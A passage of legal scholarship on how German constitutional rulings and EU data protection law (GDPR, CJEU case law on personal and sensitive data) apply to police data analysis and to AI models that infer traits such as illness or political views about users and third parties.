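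**Evaluations of named people.** The Court regarded the interference as particularly serious when a machine produces evaluations of specific people that go beyond showing matches. A search for the word "demonstration" returns matching messages, but "probably far left" is an evaluation of the teacher that appears in none of her messages. The Court's example was software that rates how dangerous someone is. An estimate of political views is a different kind of judgement, but it fits the Court's wording, and the police would presumably want it for a similar reason. The interference would be milder if the model reported only that political tension was rising in one district.

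Suppose that 1% of 100,000 writers hold the view the police are looking for. If the model recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, its list will contain 900 correct names and 4,950 wrong ones. If it wrongly flags only 0.5%, the list will still contain 495 wrong names, more than a third of the total. An officer can check a number plate reading by looking at the car, but to check a conclusion about the teacher's politics, the police would have to investigate or question her, which is the harm the Court wanted to prevent.

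Article 3(3) of the Basic Law forbids the state to disadvantage people because of their origin, faith or political opinions, among other grounds. The Court held that the risk of discrimination becomes less tolerable the more an analysis can lead to such disadvantages. A model might misjudge people who write in a dialect or a second language, but in this example an accurate model would also be a problem, because it would give the police a list of people sorted by one of the prohibited grounds.

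The Court was worried that self-learning software could develop its own profiles and move so far from its original programming that nobody could check the results. It required special safeguards for such systems, and held that a legislature that wants to allow analysis before any danger is identifiable must expressly exclude them. It is debatable whether a language model counts as self-learning, because it learns its patterns in training and the version the police use may then stay the same from one search to the next. The Court's reasons still apply, however, because police officers did not write the profile the model uses to identify radicals and cannot easily read it. The Court also required a protective framework for complex software that does not learn at all, so a provider could gain little by arguing that its model had stopped learning.

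The example is severe on nearly every factor. The police would need an identifiable danger to life or something similarly important, and a law that set this requirement. A general interest in who holds radical views would be far from enough. The answer could be different if officers had evidence that a known group was planning an attack and used a model to examine its members' messages.

### Where the comparison with an assistant weakens

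Comparing a chatbot to the police is harsh, because the police can search homes and make arrests, and nobody can choose to stay out of their files, whereas the woman who asked about grapefruit chose to use the assistant. According to the think tank interface, the judgment does not transfer directly even to the intelligence services, although it can guide legislators there.

Secrecy also made the police measures more severe, because people cannot challenge an analysis in court if they do not know about it. The woman knows that a machine is processing her words, but she is not much better able than the teacher to find out what it concludes. The consequences differ more, since a warning about a medicine is much less serious than a police investigation, and the Court considered the disadvantages that people face or have reason to fear when it judged severity.

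These differences mainly affect how severe an interference is. The Court's grounds for finding an interference at all apply only partly to the assistant. The first does not apply when the assistant answers the woman's question, because it uses her words for the purpose for which she sent them. The second was the generation of new knowledge, and the assistant may still generate such knowledge about her. But the Court held only that this knowledge *can* affect fundamental rights, and it had in mind authorities that set out to obtain it.

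The number-plate rulings are more helpful when an assistant forms an inference in passing and nobody uses it. Under the 2018 ruling, a check that lasts seconds and leaves no trace is still an interference, but the reasoning depends on the police wanting to check every driver. The Court left room for data that a system picks up only for technical reasons and discards at once, and in which the authority has no interest. An assistant that infers an illness as a by-product of answering, and keeps nothing, looks more like this exception. If its provider had instructed it to assess every user's health, even once and without storing the result, it would look more like the number-plate check.

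The Court's lowest tier gives some support to the argument that the assistant infers nothing a well-read pharmacist could not. Under that tier, an analysis that yields no more than officers could realistically have found by hand may only have to satisfy purpose limitation. The argument works for a single question a customer might ask a pharmacist, but much less well for an assistant that combines months of conversations with millions of users, because no pharmacist could realistically do that.

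### What the states did next

Legislators treated the judgment largely as guidance on how to write such laws. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of federal and state bills. He notes that in almost three dozen earlier decisions on how security authorities handle information, the Court had likewise asked for improvements without rejecting the instrument outright. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the options the Court gave them for reducing the severity of the interference with rights, above all the choice of which data to include.

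Hesse rewrote its provision in 2023 and lifted restrictions on the use of AI in December 2024. The most detailed account of the new law comes from critics, in Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, a submission to the Court for a hackers' association that the judges had heard in 2022. They report that the law lists seven broad categories of police data and excludes only material from bugged homes and remote searches of computers. It permits more complex analysis for more serious occasions but does not say which methods are allowed. Citing press investigations, they report that police now use the analysis system about 15,000 times a year, slightly more than before the judgment. The same investigations found that the police had hidden some results from officers without reducing the data that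 the system processes.

Kurz and colleagues make two points that bear directly on inferred traits. They warn that the analysis can include health data from Hessian psychiatric clinics, which must now notify the police before releasing certain patients held as a danger to others and pass on the information needed to assess the risk. They also argue that today's language models cannot meet the law's requirement that methods be reliable and largely free of error and discrimination. Part of that objection will weaken as models make fewer mistakes, but their complaint that nobody can reliably reproduce or retrace a model's results applies however accurate the models become.

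Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that merging police records into a permanent pool is already a serious interference before anyone searches it, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage periods or thresholds. If he is right, an authority could not defend a standing collection of data by promising to run only a few careful searches.

Other states have followed. The GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz discussed the resulting litigation in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*, an interview with Eickstädt and Kurz (2026). Police in four states now analyse data with Palantir's software. In September 2025, Baden-Württemberg's government introduced a bill, the *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (Landesregierung Baden-Württemberg, 2025), to bring unconnected police data together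 on one searchable platform. The news site netzpolitik.org reports in its running coverage, *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, that Saxony has passed a law extending police surveillance. In Berlin, the Left and the Greens have asked the state's constitutional court to review new powers that include automated analysis and training AI systems on police data.

On 29 April 2026, the federal government proposed similar powers for the federal police forces and for criminal investigations. The bills would also let authorities train AI models on personal data, according to a Bundestag document. At a parliamentary hearing in September, experts' views ranged from approval to complete rejection (Bundestag, *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse*, 2026). In late October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the analysis powers as planned.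 Rohrbach's *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (2026) criticises the bills for leaving open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people effective legal remedies. EU law may fill some of these gaps, because such tools regularly count as high-risk systems under the AI Act, according to Pfeffer's *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026).

The Court has not yet ruled on any of the newer laws. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* lists three further complaints. The first, filed in October 2022 against North Rhine-Westphalia's law, ended in February 2026, when the Court declined to hear it because the state had substantially amended the law. The state's data protection commissioner doubts that the new version is lawful. The other two are pending. One is a second complaint against Hesse, from June 2024, and the other is against Bavaria,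 which Moini filed in July 2025 on behalf of eight people (*Verfassungsbeschwerde*, 2025). GFF argues that Hesse has left essential rules to the police. If the Court upholds the Hessian law, a state will be able to allow AI in police analysis with few statutory rules on how it may reach its conclusions. If the Court rejects the law, legislators will have to specify which kinds of conclusions a machine may draw about a person.

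## How the right reaches companies, and whether an inference is personal data

The Basic Law binds the German state, so the police in Hesse must justify their analysis under the right to informational self-determination. The company behind an assistant is not a public authority, and it has constitutional rights of its own, such as the freedom to run a business. The woman who asked about grapefruit therefore needs a legal way to invoke the right against the company. German law provides one through the way civil courts interpret private law, and EU law provides a more direct one through the GDPR, where much depends on whether a conclusion such as "probably ill" is personal data.

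### A murder conviction in an online archive

In 1982, a German court sentenced a man to life in prison for shooting two people dead on a yacht. The magazine *Der Spiegel* named him in three articles, which its online company added to a free archive in 1999. He left prison in 2002. In 2009 he learned that a search for his name listed the articles among the top results, and he sued to stop the company from using his surname in connection with the crime. Germany's highest civil court rejected his claim. In *Right to be forgotten I* (2019), the Federal Constitutional Court overturned that decision.

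Both parties were private, so the judges had to explain how constitutional rights could affect their dispute. They relied on the long-standing German doctrine of indirect effect. Fundamental rights generally impose no direct duties on private parties, but civil courts must interpret private law, especially its open-ended clauses, in light of the values those rights express. A court then weighs one party's freedom against the other's, and may consider whether either side could avoid the situation, how unequal the parties are and how important the service is to society.

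The judges applied this doctrine to informational self-determination. They observed that private companies, often with a strong market position, increasingly provide basic services that rely on extensive data collection, and that people can hardly withhold their data without losing access to them. The judges held that between private parties, the right protects above all against opaque processing. It guards people against others who use their data to attribute to them "personal characteristics, types or profiles over which they have no control". This description, written three years before ChatGPT appeared, fits inferred traits quite well.

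Translations of the central promise differ. In the official English version, the summary gives individuals considerable influence over what information is "available on them", while the reasons refer to what information "is attributed to their person". An unofficial translation of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Right to be forgotten I* has "substantially co-deciding on the attributions that apply to one's own person", which is closest to the German noun *Zuschreibungen* (attributions). Information available on the woman might mean only facts that others have obtained. An attribution can also be something that others have worked out or got wrong, so the word covers "probably ill" whether or not she is ill. Co-deciding gives her a say, but not necessarily the final word.

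The judges' remarks on companies and opaque profiles did not decide the case. The man objected to articles that anyone, including him, could read, so the judges applied another branch of the right of personality, which protects people against public statements about them. The remarks are therefore guidance for later cases, although the judges thought the point important enough to include in the official summary.

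The right is also weaker against a company than against the state. When the state processes data, each step is a separate interference that needs a specific statutory basis. Between private parties, the Federal Constitutional Court weighs the interests of both sides. A company may in principle gather and use information for its own purposes, even if those purposes change, and the individual has no general right to determine how others use her data. The court made an exception for companies whose dominance makes their position resemble the state's, or that provide the framework for public communication. These companies may have duties close or even equal to the state's, and the constitution may require strict purpose limits and consent. A user who can switch to a competing assistant will find it hard to argue that her provider is in this position. The argument would be easier to make if her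 health insurer handled all its correspondence through one assistant.

### When European rights take over

On the same day, the Federal Constitutional Court (2019) issued a companion order, *Right to be forgotten II*. A company director had given a television interview for a programme that accused her of treating a dismissed employee unfairly. Google searches for her name returned a link headed "The dirty practices of employers" among the top results, and Google refused to remove it. She lost in the civil courts and complained that they had violated her right to informational self-determination.

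The judges tested her complaint against the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union instead of the Basic Law because the rules on what search engines may display are fully harmonised, meaning that EU law sets them uniformly for all member states. In such areas, European fundamental rights displace German ones, provided that the European protection remains sufficiently effective. Where EU law leaves member states room to choose, German rights remain the main standard. The *Spiegel* case fell into that category because EU law lets each state reconcile data protection with press freedom in its own way. The order was also the first in which the Constitutional Court itself checked how German courts apply EU law against the Charter. This check closed a gap, because individuals cannot bring a complaint of this kind to the EU's own court.

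Article 7 of the Charter guarantees respect for private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. It requires that any processing be fair, serve specified purposes and rest on consent or another legitimate basis in law, and it grants rights of access and correction. Neither article uses the phrase "informational self-determination", but most of the content of Article 8 is familiar from the Census judgment.

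The Constitutional Court held that both articles also protect people in disputes with private parties. The director still lost, because the lower court had properly weighed the broadcaster's freedom of expression and the public's interest in the programme. The judges added that a search engine's economic interests are in principle not weighty enough on their own to justify limiting that protection. When an assistant infers an illness, no broadcaster's freedom of expression is involved, so the provider would need a justification other than its revenue. The best candidate is the woman's own interest in a good answer.

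The GDPR puts these rights into practice, and it applies to companies as well as authorities. A controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data, such as consent, the performance of a contract with the person, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. This structure is similar to the distinction between interference and violation, though the GDPR does not use those terms. Processing roughly corresponds to an interference, and processing without a legal basis is unlawful even if it harms nobody. In this respect, the GDPR's requirements for companies are close to the Constitutional Court's requirements for the state, and stricter than those of German private law alone.

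The GDPR, read in light of Articles 7 and 8, would therefore mainly govern a dispute between the woman and her provider. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, would have the final say. German fundamental rights would have more influence in a dispute with her manager, because the GDPR allows member states to adopt more specific rules on employees' data.

### An asylum file and an examination paper

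The duties in the GDPR apply only to personal data. The woman's messages clearly qualify. The conclusion someone else draws from them is harder to classify, and the two leading judgments suggest different answers. Both interpret the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that defined personal data in much the same way.

The CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014) concerned three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. For each application, a case officer wrote an internal memo that recorded details such as the applicant's ethnicity, religion and statements, and then assessed them against the law. The applicants wanted to read the whole memo. The court held that the details were personal data and that the legal analysis in itself was not. The analysis might contain personal data, but it was at most information about how the authority had understood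 the law and applied it to the applicant's situation.

The judges also relied on the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check whether data about them are accurate and have errors corrected. An applicant cannot check a legal analysis in that way, so giving him access to it would have served a different aim, the transparency of public administration.

*YS* seemed to give controllers an easy defence, since they could describe any conclusion about a person as their own analysis. The CJEU narrowed that defence in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book exam four times. He asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him and received 17 documents, but not his exam script. The Irish data protection commissioner declined to investigate because in his view exam scripts are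 not generally personal data.

The CJEU disagreed and held that both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It read "any information" in the definition of personal data as covering opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, and said that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The examiner's comments met all three criteria because they expressed a view of Nowak's knowledge, were meant to record that view, and could affect his entry into the profession. They were also information about the examiner, but the same information can relate to several people. The court also held that the classification could not depend on whether it would give candidates rights of access and correction. It pointed out that a narrower reading would have removed the comments from data protection law altogether, including the rules on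 accuracy, lawful use and supervision.

*Nowak* did not overrule *YS*, and the two are consistent if the test is whether the information contains a claim about the person that someone could check. "Probably ill" is such a claim, and the woman can check it better than anyone. Its content concerns her health, and if the assistant uses it to shape an answer, its purpose and effect concern her too. *YS* would cover other parts of the process, such as the medical fact that grapefruit interferes with certain drugs and a provider's rule that the assistant should warn anyone who may be taking them. Neither is information about her. Some doubt remains about applying these cases to the assistant's inference, because both concerned words that a human had written down.

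The Dutch case also suggests that providers who must disclose saved conclusions might save fewer of them. Until July 2009 the ministry handed over minutes on request. It stopped partly because of the workload, but also because officers had begun to record less of their internal exchange of views. That was a loss for the immigration service. Saving fewer conclusions would mostly benefit the woman, although a model could still draw the same conclusion in every conversation and leave no record for her to inspect.

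### Scores and explanations

Credit agencies have drawn conclusions about strangers for decades, and their practice is closer to a language model's than an examiner's is. The CJEU (2023) examined the method of SCHUFA, a private German agency that assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

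Article 22 GDPR prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the GDPR's term for automated evaluation of personal aspects such as health, reliability or economic situation. The judges held that calculating the score can itself be the decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. That court had warned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

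In a ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, announced as *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU described what people may then demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of her automated credit rating. The information the agency gave her didn't explain the refusal, since it suggested that her credit standing was very good. The judges held that she was entitled to an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in terms she could understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every computing step would meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. An agency that invokes trade secrets must submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

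The judges also ruled out complexity as an excuse, which matters for language models because nobody can yet reliably read their conclusions from their activations. A provider could still meet the requirement by testing the model, for example by running the woman's conversation again without the question about the Thursday appointment and reporting whether the result changed. Asking the model to explain its conclusion would be weaker, because the reasoning that models write out can omit cues they relied on, and the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles *actually* applied.

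This right to an explanation covers only decisions under Article 22, so it would not help the woman much with a warning about grapefruit. It would help her in a case where her employer's promotion software inferred from her emails that she was likely to be off sick and ranked her last among the applicants. If the employer followed the ranking as closely as banks follow SCHUFA's score, the ranking would count as the decision, and she could challenge its maker.

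### Who can tell whom the data concern

Information is personal data only if someone can work out whom it concerns. The CJEU addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a dispute over a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. *Rethinking Personal Data*, an analysis by the Brussels lawyer Cédric Burton, puts the number at 1,104 out of more than 23,000. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

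The CJEU held that the comments were personal data because opinions express a person's thinking and so are closely linked to their author. It required no further test of content, purpose or effect. Data with codes in place of names remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key to the codes, but may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anybody. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the duty to inform depends on the controller's position when it collects the data.

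For the woman, the first part of the ruling covers only her own messages, because the opinions about her manager are hers. A model's conclusion about her health is not any person's thinking, so it has no author in the relevant sense. Only the three criteria in *Nowak* can link it to her.

Whom she may complain to can depend on whether a company can identify her. If she has an account with the provider, it knows who she is. If she instead uses a pharmacy's app that sends her questions without her name to another company's model, the inferred illness may be personal data for the pharmacy but not for the model's operator. Burton points out that on this logic the GDPR would not apply to such a recipient at all, so the operator would not have to answer requests for access or deletion. The woman would have to go to the pharmacy, which might not know what the model had inferred. However, the GDPR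 might still apply to the operator, because her messages could mention her employer, her town and an unusual job, which together might identify her. The data also become personal again once they reach someone who can identify her.

### The inferred illness at each stage

The provider needs a legal basis for using the woman's messages, whether or not its conclusion about her is personal data. If answering her includes assessing her health, the legal basis must cover that too. The contract with her may be enough when the assistant needs the conclusion to warn her, but it is much less likely to be enough when the answer does not use the conclusion. Health data also need a further justification under Article 9 GDPR, and the CJEU has dealt separately with when an inference triggers that requirement.

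It is unsettled whether the conclusion is itself personal data before anyone has written it down. It meets the criteria in *Nowak* because it concerns her health and can change the answer even when unstated, as Lindsey and colleagues found with an unnamed diagnosis of preeclampsia. The GDPR also covers automated processing, even if no human reads the data. But a provider that received an access request would have nothing to hand over unless it searched the activations for a possible illness and recorded it, which would create a health record where none had existed. It seems more sensible to apply the rules on lawful and fair use from the start, and the rights to access, correction and deletion once the conclusion exists in some lasting form.

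A reply that mentions "your condition" contains personal data about the woman. Telling her doesn't disclose the data to anyone else, but if the assistant put the same sentence into an email it was drafting to her manager, the provider would have to justify a disclosure. German courts could then also treat the sentence as a statement about her, under the branch of the right of personality that the court relied on in the *Spiegel* case.

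Once the assistant saves "user probably has this illness" under a user's account, the note is personal data on any reading of *Nowak*. She can request access to it, and under *YS* a full summary is enough if she can understand it and check its accuracy. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU reiterated that data a controller generates itself fall under Article 14 GDPR, which sets out what controllers must tell people about data they did not obtain from them. The provider should therefore tell her, without being asked, that it holds a diagnosis she never typed, unless an exception applies.

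Personal data is harder to correct than it may seem, because the CJEU held in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the controller holds the data. An exam candidate cannot correct his wrong answers afterwards, because they show what he knew at the time. But the data would be inaccurate if someone mixed up two scripts and attributed another candidate's answers to him. An assistant's record would likewise be inaccurate if it listed the woman as ill because she had asked about her father's tablets.

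If the tablets were hers, but she is healthy and took them for something trivial, the provider could reply that the note records an estimate, and that a 95% estimate is not wrong merely because she belongs to the other 5%. The Article 29 Working Party accepted a version of this argument in its guidelines on profiling. In its example, a medical practice's computer places a patient in a group that is likely to develop heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if he never develops it, although he may add a statement of his own.

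The argument is weaker for an assistant's memory. An examiner's comment is meant to record an assessment, but the assistant keeps its note so that it can treat the woman as ill in later conversations. For that purpose, a false trait is inaccurate, however likely it was when the model inferred it. The word "probably" may also disappear when the assistant rewrites its notes. Still, a right to correct errors gives her no say over whether the inference was reasonable, a gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt want to close.

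To show that the note is wrong, she may also have to reveal why she really took the tablets, which would give the provider better health data than it had before. Deletion avoids this, because she need not prove anything about her health if the provider no longer needs the note. In *Nowak*, the CJEU considered that an examination board no longer needs identifiable scripts once nobody can challenge the result. By the same reasoning, a conclusion that the assistant drew to answer one question about grapefruit is no longer needed once the answer is complete.

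Deleting the note may not be enough, because the three questions may still be in her chat history, and a model that reads them can infer the illness again. An instruction not to infer this illness would itself name the illness and link it to her account. A provider could avoid this by blocking the model's access to her old conversations, or by blocking all health notes about her without recording why.

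The law is strictest when the provider passes the inference on to others. The provider then needs a new justification under purpose limitation and must tell the woman who the recipients of her data are. If an insurer bases her premium on the inference, the ruling on SCHUFA could make the inference itself an automated decision. Replacing her name with a code would not remove the provider's own duties, since it would still hold the key. This situation also comes closest to the one the Constitutional Court had in mind in 2019, in which others attribute a profile to a person and use it in ways she cannot see, affecting her chances in life.

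### A question about the neighbour

The GDPR does not apply to a natural person who processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A man who pastes a year of messages from his neighbour into an assistant and asks whether she has a drinking problem probably falls within this exemption if he is only curious and tells nobody. Her manager would not be exempt if he asked the same question in the course of his work.

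The CJEU has read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled on Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish who had written on a public web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. The court held that the exemption did not cover a page that an indefinite number of people could read. In 2014 it denied the exemption to František Ryneš, a Czech man whose security camera filmed the public footpath outside his house. The man who asks about his neighbour would therefore lose the exemption if he posted the answer online. It is much less clear whether he would lose it by sending the answer to two friends.

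The exemption protects him but not the company. A recital in the GDPR's explanatory preamble states that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors who provide the means for such private activities. If the provider stores the conversation or trains on it, it processes data about a neighbour who has no account, did not agree to this and is unlikely to find out. The provider may not know who she is, which would limit its obligations to her. She is worse off than the woman with the grapefruit, who can at least open her own memory settings.

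She may still have a claim against the man himself. Where the GDPR does not apply, German private law does, including the Civil Code provisions under which the convicted man sued *Spiegel*'s online company. German courts must interpret these provisions in light of her right of personality. They would probably do little about a private suspicion, since people have always speculated about their neighbours, but could act once he spread it.

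### Whether the model itself holds personal data

A separate dispute is whether a trained model itself contains personal data in its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model does not store personal data. Training breaks text into fragments and records mathematical relationships between them, and in the authority's view these relationships do not refer to any individual. Merely storing a model would then not count as processing personal data, and people could exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over its weights. Unlawful training would not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

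The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even unintentionally, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Developers must document this assessment for each model.

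The disagreement is partly empirical. Models can reproduce some passages from their training data word for word. Hamburg treated such cases as exceptions that do not change the nature of the model, while the Board wants models tested for them. *EDPS v SRB* partly supports each side. A company that runs a model and has no realistic way to extract anyone's data could argue that the model is anonymous in its hands, but a developer that still has the training set is in a weaker position. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal*, a legal commentary on the ruling, discusses a related consequence for developers, which is that some training data without names may fall outside the GDPR.

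Courts have since considered, in copyright law, whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, because simple prompts made the models reproduce them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store its training images. Neither ruling binds a data protection authority, and data protection law concerns information about people rather than the expression of a work. The Munich reasoning still makes it harder to argue that a model's parameters can never contain its training data.

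This dispute matters less for inferred traits than the attention it has received might suggest. Someone whose illness was reported in the press may want the weights changed so that the model stops revealing it, and whether the law gives her that claim depends on who is right. But the woman with the grapefruit may not appear in the training data. The model infers her illness from her own messages and general knowledge about medicines, and could do so just as easily if every trace of her were removed from the weights. Hamburg and the Board agree that the GDPR covers her messages and the answers she receives.

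## EU rulings on inferred health, sexuality and political views

Article 9 GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies. It covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs or trade union membership, data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person. The exceptions include explicit consent, treatment by medical staff who owe secrecy, and data that the person has manifestly made public. They do not include performing a contract or the controller's legitimate interest. A provider may therefore have a legal basis for answering the woman's question about grapefruit and still break the law if the question counts as data about her health. In practice it would usually need her explicit consent.

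She named no illness, so the outcome depends on whether Article 9 also covers data from which someone could infer one. The CJEU has ruled on this question three times since 2022 and chose the broad reading each time.

### A partner's name on a public website

Lithuanian law required the heads of organisations that receive public money to declare private interests that could conflict with their duties. They had to name their spouse, cohabitee or partner, and list gifts worth more than €150 and transactions worth more than €3,000 from the previous year. The Chief Official Ethics Commission published most of this on its website. In 2018 it found that the director of an environmental organisation, known in the case as OT, had broken the law by not filing a declaration. OT told a court in Vilnius that publication would invade the privacy of everyone named in the declaration, and the court referred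 the matter to the CJEU.

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU accepted that preventing corruption is a legitimate aim, but found that publishing the names of partners and relatives online went beyond what was strictly necessary. The ethics commission could check the declarations without putting them online.

The CJEU then considered whether the names were sensitive data. Declarants did not have to state their sexual orientation, but a reader who sees that a man's partner is called Jonas can infer it. The court held that Article 9 covers data that disclose sexual orientation indirectly, through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The article uses "revealing" for some kinds of data, which suggests that indirect disclosure counts, but "concerning" for health and sexual orientation, which suggests a closer link. As the law firm Wiggin explains,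 the court rejected a narrower reading based on this difference because it would have protected some kinds of sensitive data better than others.

The broad reading was easy to accept on these facts because the clue was strong, linked to a name and readable by anyone. The ruling does not settle how weak a clue can be and still count. *Special category data by inference*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, expected the ruling to have a significant impact on organisations that process personal data.

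### Wrong guesses and unwanted knowledge

The second case arose in 2019, when Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, forbade Facebook to combine users' accounts with data about their visits to other websites without their consent. Facebook received these data through embedded features such as the "Like" button, so it could learn that an account holder had registered with a dating site or visited a political party's page. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that collecting such data, linking them to an account and using them is processing of sensitive data if it can reveal a protected trait of the user or anyone else. It left the national court to decide whether the data in question could do so.

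The judges added that the prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. They also held that if a company collects sensitive and other data as a block and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole block under the prohibition. A long chat history could easily be such a block.

The third case came from a dispute between two German pharmacists. One, who ran the Lindenapotheke, sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon that only pharmacies may sell. The other sued for unfair competition because customers had not consented to the processing of their health data. The order form asked for a name, a delivery address and product details.

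Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who proposed a solution to the court before the judges ruled, thought that customers' medicine orders were not health data. People buy such medicines for relatives or to keep at home, and he thought a conclusion about someone's health needed some degree of certainty before it could trigger Article 9. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) the judges disagreed. They held that an order links a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person, and that it is enough that the customer probably needs the medicine. If the medicine is for somebody else, the seller may be able to identify that person and draw conclusions about their health. In March 2025 Germany's highest civil court applied the ruling and held that the pharmacist had needed the customers' explicit consent.

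| Ruling | Must the conclusion be correct? | How certain must it be? | Must the controller want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian declarations (2022) | Not discussed | Not discussed, though the clue was strong | Not discussed, though the authority was looking for conflicts of interest |
| Meta (2023) | No | The data must allow a trait to be revealed, which the national court decides | No |
| *Lindenapotheke* (2024) | No | A certain probability is enough | No |

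A case about inferred political views reached the CJEU as a claim for compensation. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate which parties people were likely to favour, based on social and demographic criteria. It inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party and stored the result, but did not pass it on. He claimed €1,000, saying that this had upset him and left him feeling exposed. The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop, and the country's Supreme Court treated the estimate as sensitive data even though it was only a statistical probability. In May 2023 the CJEU held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must show damage, but it need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

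The case closely resembles that of an assistant that saves "probably ill" about a user and shows the note to nobody. Storing the estimate was unlawful even though no one else had seen it, which fits the view that informational self-determination means control over one's own data. To get compensation, however, a claimant has to show that the storage affected them.

### Whether every message becomes sensitive

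If a partner's name is sensitive data, so is the sentence "my wife is collecting the children", which reveals the writer's probable sexual orientation. A request for a halal recipe suggests a religion, and a question about union dues suggests union membership. Read literally, the rulings would require explicit consent before an assistant processed such routine messages, even to help with a shopping list, and the writer cannot consent on the wife's behalf. The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference makes nearly all personal data potentially sensitive, so the law should regulate harm and risk instead of categories of data.

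Language models strengthen this objection because what a text can reveal depends on who reads it, and a capable model can draw conclusions that an Amazon seller would miss. The scope of Article 9 would then expand each time models improved, even if users kept writing the same things.

Two narrower tests would keep the category of sensitive data small. One treats data as sensitive only if the controller intends to infer the trait. The other, which resembles Szpunar's proposal, treats data as sensitive only if the inference is sufficiently certain. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection authority, has used both in its guidance on special category data. Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), would start from the controller's purpose but keep the context as a backstop, so that a company could not escape the rules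 merely by claiming no interest in the trait.

Applied to the three questions from the first section, with the threshold for certainty set at 90%, the tests give these results:

| Data | What the data can reveal (CJEU) | Intention | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Thursday appointment alone | Probably not covered | Covered only if the provider is looking for ill users | Not covered |
| The grapefruit question alone | Probably covered, because it links medicine to a person | The same | Not covered, at 17% |
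| All three questions together | Covered | The same | Covered at 95%, but not at the 45% that results if the clues overlap |
| A saved note, "probably ill" | Covered | Covered if the provider designed the memory to record health | Depends on the same estimate |

The certainty test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can check the assumptions behind the figure for a particular user. It also gives the least protection to people whom a model misjudges. If an assistant classed a healthy woman as ill on weak evidence, Article 9 would not protect her because the evidence was weak, even though she could lose a job over the mistake.

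Intention is a better test when a person asks the question. A manager who pastes in the woman's emails and asks whether she is hiding an illness plainly intends to find out. The provider of a general assistant has usually only instructed the model to be helpful and adapt to the user, and the model may take her health into account because doing so improves the answer. The provider could truthfully deny any interest in illness while its product responded to signs of illness every day. The CJEU's rule on unwanted knowledge covers this situation.

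The CJEU's test also helps users because it depends on what the data can reveal. The woman does not have to prove that the model inferred anything, which she could rarely do.

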